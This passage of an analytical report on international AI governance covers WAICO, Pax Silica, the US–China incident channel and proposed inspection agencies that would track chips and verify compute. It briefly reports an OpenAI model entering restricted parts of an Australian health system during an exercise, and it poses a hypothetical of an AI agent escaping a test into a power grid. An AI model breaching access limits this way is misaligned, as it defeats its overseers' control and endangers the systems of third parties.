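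Basu expects China to build agreement within WAICO first and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. China has already found support there without WAICO. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution linking AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty, and a group of 80 countries and UN agencies that China leads with Zambia now works on capacity-building. WAICO's 38 countries hold only a fifth of the votes at the UN, and those that also work with Europe and the United States may not vote with the rest. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. The WAICO signatures since then weaken that claim, but his doubt that these countries would adopt China's whole approach still seems sound.

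WAICO may have more effect through technology than through votes. Blablová expects norms to spread with infrastructure and models "rather than through documents". If a country trains its officials on Chinese systems and buys compatible equipment, Chinese technical standards become the easiest to keep. American companies similarly gain influence when governments build on their products. HRIC (2026), a report by the campaign group Human Rights in China, raises the more specific concern that political restrictions built into Chinese models will influence AI systems abroad.

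Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, doubts that China can profit much from this. Open weights help Chinese models spread, but companies struggle to charge for something anyone can download, and fierce competition has already cut their margins. If the companies run short of money, China's government will have to subsidize the models it offers to the world or accept fewer of them.

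### Human rights

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of sovereignty frees digital governance from international human rights law and makes authoritarian technology look like a legitimate alternative. In his view, WAICO would help normalize these practices by training officials and building networks among governments, even if it never wrote a binding rule. He considers Serbia's membership a warning for Europe.

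WAICO's purposes and functions, as Magliveras describes them, refer to ethical and human-centred AI but do not mention human rights. Unlike the Global Partnership, WAICO does not ask applicants to show that they promote AI grounded in those rights. But the difference may be smaller in practice, since the Partnership admitted Saudi Arabia. China and its supporters would answer that rich countries have used talk of rights to exclude others, and that a clinic with a working diagnostic system also serves human dignity.

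Membership does not legally protect a government from criticism. Kenya's and South Africa's courts can still apply their constitutions to a surveillance system, and Serbia still answers to the European Court of Human Rights. Caster's concern applies more to countries where courts are weak and foreign partners were the main source of pressure. A ministry there that wants facial recognition could get training, advice and a supplier through WAICO without anyone asking how the police will use it.

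## Pax Silica and the US–China dialogue

The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and has stayed out of WAICO. Its government opposes giving international bodies authority over AI and has instead built Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains. Pax Silica's members are trying to depend less on Chinese suppliers, but in 2026 the United States also opened talks with China about AI risks.

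### The American argument against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The US government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The argument behind this policy has five steps:

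1. AI will largely decide which countries are rich and secure. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)
2. Common rules would slow down the country in the lead. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.
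3. International bodies do not answer to American voters, and rivals can influence them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration accused many such bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.
4. Bodies that begin by discussing AI may end up controlling it. After the United States agreed to talks with China, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".
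5. American institutions should therefore govern American AI, and the United States should cooperate abroad only where each government keeps control.

The fourth step matters most, because voting against a panel that only writes reports makes sense mainly if such bodies tend to gain power. The OECD's definition of AI, which is now part of EU law, is some evidence that voluntary texts do. But European legislators made it law, and the United States could not have stopped them by staying out of the OECD.

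The argument also leaves out harm that crosses borders. American law cannot stop a model trained abroad from helping someone attack an American hospital. The administration accepts this when it talks to China about shared risks, so its position is narrower than the speeches suggest. It is willing to discuss those risks with a rival but not to let an international body decide how to respond.

Like the US government, China's government appeals to sovereignty and says that each country should choose its own path in AI. American officials say international bureaucracies threaten that choice, while Chinese officials say the threat comes from powerful states that interfere in other countries or cut off their supplies. China can therefore defend sovereignty and still want the UN at the centre of AI governance. It also favours the UN because most members are developing countries, whose support it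 seeks.

The United States and China also give other countries different advice about sovereignty. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, and that countries should not wait until they can build everything themselves. China stresses the freedom to choose suppliers without pressure to take sides. Each position suits the country promoting it, because the United States has the most advanced models to sell and China gains if American partners feel free to buy from it too.

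### Pax Silica

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the Pax Silica partnership in December 2025, according to The Next Web. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material for silicon chips. In a non-binding declaration, the founders supported cooperation along the whole technology supply chain. Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) describes the aim as joint projects and export controls that would make members less reliant on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models.

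Minerals are a concern because China has a near-monopoly on several that chipmakers need, and it restricted supplies in retaliation during the tariff war that Trump began in 2025.

Seven more partners, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed before a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Another ten joined at the summit: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. Tanner and colleagues report that this brought the total to 24 signatories. By August there were 25. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, probably because most of the signatories do not recognize it as a state. More than a dozen "affiliate" countries also took part in the summit.

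A government joins Pax Silica by signing the declaration, apparently at the invitation of the US State Department, which coordinates the partnership. Tanner and colleagues do not mention a vote by existing partners or a formal test like the one the Global Partnership on AI applies. The membership suggests that the State Department looks for countries that are useful to the supply chain. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals, and Panama operates the Panama Canal. Shared political values seem to matter less, since Kazakhstan and Qatar are not democracies.

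The United States funds the partnership. On 1 July the State Department invited applications to the Pax Fund, which uses money originally provided under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking. The department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, so the total would be at most $150 million. That can pay for software and trial projects but not for a new supply chain, since a single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

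The planned platform would identify trusted shippers and record where goods come from. For example, a South Korean company sending memory chips to Chile through a Panamanian port would hold a credential. Customs officers and port operators would see the chips' origin through the systems they already use, so that the shipment clears faster. The trial will begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other Pax Silica members may join later if it works.

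The same records could help officials notice when restricted chips go missing in transit, which would make export controls easier to enforce. This would be a real advance, since few AI institutions have any form of verification. But the platform would track only the hardware, not what anyone does with it. Panama would get faster trade but give up some digital sovereignty, because part of its customs work would depend on an American-funded system.

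### The AI Opportunity statement and the draft letter

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement is separate from the Pax Silica declaration, although many governments signed both. Pax Silica members have access to shared investment opportunities in AI-related projects. Countries that signed only the June statement endorsed a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States, a commitment that Reuters calls symbolic.

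In mid-August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is "a commitment" that a country cannot combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that countries which also joined China's framework would lose their place in the US-led coalition. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

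The draft goes to every signatory of the June statement but relies on their having signed the Pax Silica declaration, which some did not do. It is unclear what those countries would lose.

The draft letter had no date, and the State Department would not comment on it. The Next Web reported later in August that the letter was still unsent, and by early December there was no public sign that the department had sent it. The threat may have affected governments anyway, because they could read about it in the news.

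### The case for exclusivity

The official who spoke to Reuters argued that a country cannot credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". This resembles the theory that strict entry requirements reveal a government's intentions. A country that gives up WAICO to stay in Pax Silica shows that it values the partnership, but membership is very weak evidence of this if the country can join both.

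Partners' close ties to China also create practical problems for Pax Silica. Members are meant to coordinate export controls, and a partner with such ties could pass on restricted chips or sensitive plans. The United States hopes to deny China resources for building the most advanced AI, which is harder if partners supply both sides.

These are good reasons to restrict what partners do with chips and confidential information, but weaker reasons to object to their membership of WAICO. Kazakhstan could leave WAICO and still sell minerals to China, or stay and sell them to the United States. A condition on the sale of particular goods would deal with the problem more directly. If Pax Silica expelled Kazakhstan, it would also lose the minerals that made the country an attractive partner in June.

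China's embassy in Washington answered that politicizing technology "will only stifle global AI advances". *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the American approach coercive and expected it to fail. Their warning that the approach could split supply chains is reasonable, though China has also used its control of minerals to pressure other countries.

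### Does pressure to choose limit sovereignty?

Pax Silica's exclusivity does not reduce its members' legal sovereignty. They signed the declaration voluntarily, it is non-binding, and they may choose whom they work with. States accept stricter conditions elsewhere. EU members, for example, cannot make their own trade agreements with outside countries.

It is harder to say whether the pressure amounts to interference. A government's choice of AI partners affects which systems its hospitals, schools and ministries use, and China explicitly includes that choice in its idea of sovereignty. The letter would interfere with domestic decisions in that sense, even though the United States would not be telling Kazakhstan how to run its courts or censor its internet. Under a narrower definition, it would only set a condition for a benefit that nobody has a right to receive.

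Exclusivity would probably affect digital sovereignty most. A country with two suppliers can turn to one if the other raises its prices or cuts off access. It loses that protection if it has to reject China. The American government has already shown that it may restrict foreign access to American models. Exclusivity would make more sense for partners if the United States guaranteed them chips and models in return, but neither the June statement nor the small Pax Fund provides this guarantee.

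How much pressure governments feel also depends on what they could lose. Missing a chance at a pilot project is a small loss, especially for a country that gets little from Pax Silica now. A threat to take away licences to buy advanced chips would be serious, but the reported passages of the draft contain no such threat.

### How the dialogue with China began

The United States was preparing for talks with China while trying to draw partners away from it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the governments with a broader purpose that included improving AI governance for the international community (Xinhua,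 *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

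*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, and to be able to warn each other directly about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the talks include no commitment to slow AI development.

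### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments published separate accounts in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than any human. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to use the new name, but China's account kept the old one.

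| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both terms seem to mean the same thing for now, but the vocabulary could cause practical problems if one side later argued that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models.

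Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That meeting was the November exchange if IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) was right to interpret the September text as referring to it. Two days before the meeting, the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced a separate session in which officials or technical experts worked through the agenda that Bessent described.

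The accounts of Shenzhen differ more than those from September. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi calls for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions.

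Bessent's own description also changed during the interview, from "any" military decision to "major" military actions. The broader version would require human involvement even when a drone selects a single target, while the narrower one might apply only to the launch of a large attack. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

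In an earlier and more precise agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of force, but Bessent's description is the only public account of it so far.

### Why rivals might agree on notification first

Each country gains by racing to develop AI while the other holds back. Reporting an accident is a smaller sacrifice because a country can do it without slowing its AI development. This makes reporting acceptable to Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

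Companies face the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their AI development in September 2026, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

An early warning can prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's network, where Chinese officials notice it. Without an explanation, there is a 30% chance they take it for an attack and retaliate. If retaliation would do the United States 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 3. A prompt warning reduces the chance to 5% and the expected harm from retaliation to 0.5, but admitting the failure does 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. The total is 1.5, so the United States does better by giving the warning.

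The result changes if the incident is hard to detect. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that Chinese officials would discover it and retaliate. The expected loss from silence is then 0.5, while the loss from admitting the failure is at least 1. A government will therefore tend to report the incidents that its rival would probably find anyway. These reports still help to prevent wars, but neither side will learn about all of the other's accidents.

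Cold War agreements came in a similar order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They did not agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles until 1972. Notification did not make limits inevitable, but it gave the two governments some practice in dealing with each other.

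American and Chinese officials have had less encouraging experience with such channels, which work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What the arrangement lacks

The two governments have published no joint text. Their separate summaries do not define an incident or specify who would send a warning, how quickly, or what the other side should do next. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche thinks these gaps could allow a government to mistake a technical failure for an attack. A short agreement with a few examples of reportable incidents would fill most of these gaps without restricting anyone's AI development.

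The dialogue has no permanent secretariat either, so progress depends on meetings between the leaders and on officials who also handle other disputes. Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, negotiates on trade as well. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The governments kept talking, but a more serious dispute could stop the AI talks along with their other negotiations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

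Verification is also missing, since neither side can inspect the other's laboratories or check whether it has reported every serious accident. Even an honest government may not know about an accident, because private companies run most frontier models and would have to tell their own government first. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals no sensitive details. That might build some trust, although he expects mutual suspicion to hinder it.

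The US–China channel does not include other countries, although an AI incident can affect them. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian health statistics system during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a founding member of Pax Silica, but the US–China agreement would not require either government to warn Australia about such an incident.

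## Proposals for an agency that could inspect AI development

No international body can enter a data centre to find out what AI developers are training there, and the talks between the United States and China have not changed that. Researchers have proposed several agencies that could do this, most of them based partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear sites around the world.

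### How nuclear inspection works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras.

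For a long time IAEA inspectors went mostly where governments invited them. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. The agency's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that is voluntary for each state. States that accept it declare much more, including some research that involves no nuclear material, and let inspectors visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states now have one in force.

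If the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

A state may leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), but inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009.

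International nuclear inspections are a large exception to non-interference, but governments consent to each step. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons. However, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes do not have to accept the same inspections. An AI agency would have a harder job, because the states it most needed to inspect would be the most powerful ones.

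### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining national rules, an agency to check them and an agreement on chips.

The national rules would apply to any company planning a training run above a set amount of compute, currently 10^26 operations. The company would tell its government beforehand and assess the risks. Companies might later need regulators' approval for each run, as they do for rocket launches. Regulators would also set security standards, audit the largest data centres and have independent testers examine models before release. Belfield would rather regulate models by their capabilities, but developers often discover these only after training, when someone could already have stolen the model.

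An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries met them. Belfield expected it to grow out of the AI summits and the network of government evaluators. It would start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and then add remote monitoring. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undisclosed training run, but the auditor does not learn what it is computing. Visits to data centres would come last. The IAEA also developed in stages, and settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

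Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its power. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards, making the chips what club theory calls a club good. The threat of losing access is credible because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. A register would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, and reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start it.

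Belfield sees advantages in including China but thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely. He expects rivalry, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage to keep China out. He also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. The project might eventually get first claim on the best chips. China would not belong to it either, but the project's members could share some evidence with China to show that they were not planning a surprise.

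### What has changed since 2024

Several of the policies Belfield built on no longer exist. He took the 10^26 threshold partly from an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report training runs of that size to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California has since used the same threshold in a state law that requires developers to publish their safety plans but not to get approval for a training run.

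In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule somewhat like the chip agreement. It would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, with exceptions for companies that met security standards. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls on China remain, but they do not reward a country for regulating AI well.

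Belfield also expected the summits to agree on risk thresholds, but they stopped pursuing these after Seoul. Most importantly, his plan needs American leadership, and the current administration rejects international control of AI. The EU's AI Act is probably the most durable part of his plan's foundation, because it still bases duties on training compute, although its threshold is 10^25 operations.

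### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories. It follows the model of civil aviation, in which a UN agency audits governments and leaves them to supervise their own airlines. If a government's standards decline, other countries can refuse entry to its airlines' aircraft.

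An International AI Organization would certify countries that license training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

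Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply these trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker would then be the default, whereas in most agreements each government hopes that another will do it. They admit that the arrangement could unravel quickly if a country with a large market left, because others might follow and the threat of exclusion would lose its force.

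Similar systems have changed governments' behaviour. The share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though this does not prove that criminals laundered less money. AI would be harder to police at the border than aircraft, because a product may show no sign of which model was used to make it.

Unlike the organization, two other models that Ho and others discussed in a 2023 survey of possible AI institutions would not inspect anyone. One is a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, and the UN has since set up such a panel for AI. The other is a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

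### A treaty to halt frontier training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and fear that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would have to give written approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

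Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The proposed limit is 16 because that many H100s, each running at 40% of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council. The Council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. Sanctions would normally be the first response to a serious violation. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined, and other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. That promise could not bind the country under attack. Many international lawyers would also doubt that training a model is a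 threat that permits force in self-defence.

The draft treaty would also limit members' legal sovereignty more than any existing AI body does, except the EU. The United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves. Other countries could comment on the change but not vote on it.

| | Agency with chip agreement | Certification of countries | Treaty to halt training |
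|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States and allies, probably without China | A group of aligned states, then others | United States and China, then all states |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above about 10^24, or a data centre with over 1,000 advanced chips | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
| Verification | Chip register and remote checks, later visits | Audits of national regulators | Inspectors on site, chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers |
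| Penalty | No new advanced chips | Loss of trade in AI products, possibly of chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Exit | No rule specified, but chip supplies could stop | Possible at the cost of market access | A state outside the treaty loses its access to AI chips and may face force |

Finke discusses withdrawal in more detail. He imagines a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, and recommends that a state be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about that long, so members could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly started to catch up. However, a member that wanted to race could also use the clause to leave lawfully.

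### An undeclared data centre

Suppose Belfield's scheme is in force, and a company in a member country secretly installs 20,000 H100 chips in a warehouse. Running at 40% of full speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in a little under five months.

The chip register is the most likely way to catch the company. It might show that a reseller sold the chips to a hospital group, where a random audit finds none of them. The hospital group, as the last recorded holder, then has to explain where they went. If the chips have a location check, it would also reveal that they had been moved, because a signal takes longer to reach a chip that is farther away than it should be. Usage reports would not help, since the company has not told anyone that the data centre exists.

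The national regulator would normally enter first, under its own country's law. The agency's auditors could enter only if the government had agreed to such visits, a step Belfield leaves until the final stage of his plan. Until then, the agency could only request access.

Belfield does not specify who would declare a country non-compliant, or by what vote. This is a serious gap because governments would fight hardest over that decision. In practice, the decision would rest largely with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make the chips and the machines that produce them.

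If the government cooperated, it could stop the run and punish the company. If it protected the company, exporters would stop sending it new chips until it complied. The 20,000 chips in the warehouse would keep working unless the manufacturer had built in a way to disable them, so the company could finish training and send copies of the model abroad. Losing future chips would strongly deter a country that plans to stay at the frontier for years, but only weakly deter somebody who needs just one dangerous model.

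### Is software too easy to hide?

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software, which people can copy and send anywhere. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes a lot of physical infrastructure. By 2030 a single run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. The AI supply chain also has fewer suppliers than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each sensitive good on the main nuclear export list, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

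Inspectors could be effective by slowing cheating down, even if they could not make it impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years, by which time the result would hardly matter.

The methods for doing this are less developed than the argument for them. Scher and colleagues describe remote checks on chips as at an early stage and would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access. They also warn that inspectors must first find the existing chips, since an owner who wants to hide some can avoid installing the monitoring software. These problems are reasons to start tracking chips well before any treaty, and they weaken Belfield's hope that remote monitoring could spare governments most of the intrusion.

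### Thresholds that go out of date

A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^24 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

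The proposals differ over how the threshold should change over time. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it covers only the few largest models of the day and other developers are spared the paperwork. That makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. But if a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous however little it costs, the threshold has to fall as such models become cheaper, and inspectors have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones, every year.

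Scher and colleagues want to slow this process by banning research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names three factors that affect how well such a ban can be checked: researchers need compute to test their ideas, few people can advance the frontier, and AI is likely to take over much of the research. The first two help inspectors. The third could help or hinder them, because AI systems doing research cannot be whistleblowers in the ordinary sense, but they run on chips that inspectors can count.

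A ban on research would be the most intrusive part of any of these proposals. It would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and the draft treaty would also have members offer asylum to one another's whistleblowers. China's government would probably regard that as interference, and the American government might too.

### Who gets the chips

Belfield accepts that countries could resent his chip agreement as they resent the NPT, which divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. He answers that a country could earn access by meeting the standards, whereas the American controls he was writing about gave China no way to do this. His proposed agency would also help members with skills and computing power.

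This answer works better for a country like Kenya, which could meet the standards and buy chips, than for China. If the members excluded China, it could not earn access however well it regulated its companies, so it would have a strong reason to build its own supply chain and train models more efficiently. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models despite years of export controls. Belfield concedes that his plan is much less attractive if better algorithms can make up for missing chips.

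Even a member in good standing would lose some digital sovereignty. One feature Belfield considers would slow or stop a chip unless another party kept renewing its permission to run. This would make smuggling chips pointless, but a hospital that ran on them would depend on a foreign government's approval every day. Developing countries would have good reason to demand a vote on who could withhold that approval.

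### Would the leading states let inspectors in?

The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets, which their governments regard as a military asset. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers agreed on stopping others from getting nuclear weapons, while the interests of the leading AI states partly diverge. The leading AI states all want to prevent a global catastrophe and to keep smaller actors from threatening them with AI, but some might use inspections to learn what a rival's companies can do.

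Certification of countries goes furthest to meet this concern, because each country's regulators would inspect its own companies. But rival countries would then have to trust each other's regulators. China and the United States would be unlikely to accept each other's certificates as proof that no secret project existed.

Scher and colleagues instead let the United States and China inspect each other, with support from their own intelligence services. The proposal's Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which is a weakness because either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in that treaty's first 25 years.

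Finke thinks governments' willingness to accept inspection depends mainly on how afraid they are. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at at least one in three, and states that joined the NPT a few years later accepted checks they would otherwise have thought too burdensome. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US–China incident channel would be one such measure if it works.

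## The institutions compared

The proposed inspection agencies would have much more authority than any existing AI body except the EU. The table compares eleven existing arrangements on the same six questions. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and WAICO's founding agreement were not yet in force in early December 2026, so their rows describe the rules that will apply once they take effect.

| Body | Who may join | Main purpose | Who decides | What binds | Who checks | How to leave |
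|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and panel | All UN members | Shared evidence and discussion | Co-chairs and experts write the texts | Nothing | Nobody | Stay away |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that meet three conditions, if every member agrees | Advice on responsible AI | Plenary of members | Yearly dues | Members compare policies | Free to leave |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7, with a wider Friends Group | Reporting by AI companies | G7 governments | Voluntary code | OECD staff, for completeness only | Stop reporting |
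| Council of Europe treaty | Negotiating states, others by invitation | Human rights | Conference of the Parties; amendments need every party | Treaty duties | Parties report on themselves | About three months' notice |
| AI summits | States the host invites | Changes with the host | Each government chooses whether to sign | Nothing | Nobody | Stay away |
| International Network | Ten founding members | Methods for testing advanced models | Agreement among members | Nothing | Nobody checks members | Free to leave |
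| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | One standards body per country | Technical standards | Two-thirds of participating members, with at most a quarter of all votes against | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Private auditors, for some standards | End participation |
| WAICO | Any state the Council approves | Development | Consensus, or else two-thirds of votes | Dues and internal rules | Nobody, so far | One year's notice |
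| Pax Silica | States the US invites, apparently | Supply chains | US State Department coordinates | Nothing | Shipment tracking, if a trial works | Free to leave |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | AI risks and incidents | Both must agree | Political promises | Nobody | Stop talking |
| EU AI Act | EU members | Safety and rights | Parliament and a weighted majority of ministers | Directly applicable law | Regulators and courts | Leave the EU |

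Only the EU AI Act imposes legal duties today. The two treaties would add more, but each has just one ratification so far.

Institutions with stricter entry rules do not necessarily impose stricter duties. According to the OECD, new members of the Global Partnership must meet its three conditions and keep meeting them. The only fixed cost of membership is a small yearly fee. SC 42 is open to every country, but a law or contract can make its standards compulsory for a company.

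Joining either the Council of Europe's treaty or WAICO requires approval from those already in it, despite claims of openness. In 2024 the Council of Europe said that any country could join its treaty by committing to comply, as Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reported, and China makes a similar claim about WAICO. WAICO is the more open of the two because no single member is likely to have a veto.

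### An index of fifteen texts

Guey and colleagues compared AI institutions by giving them scores. In June 2026, a month before the signing in Shanghai, they read the founding texts of fifteen institutions and instruments. They gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles, and combined five of these into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

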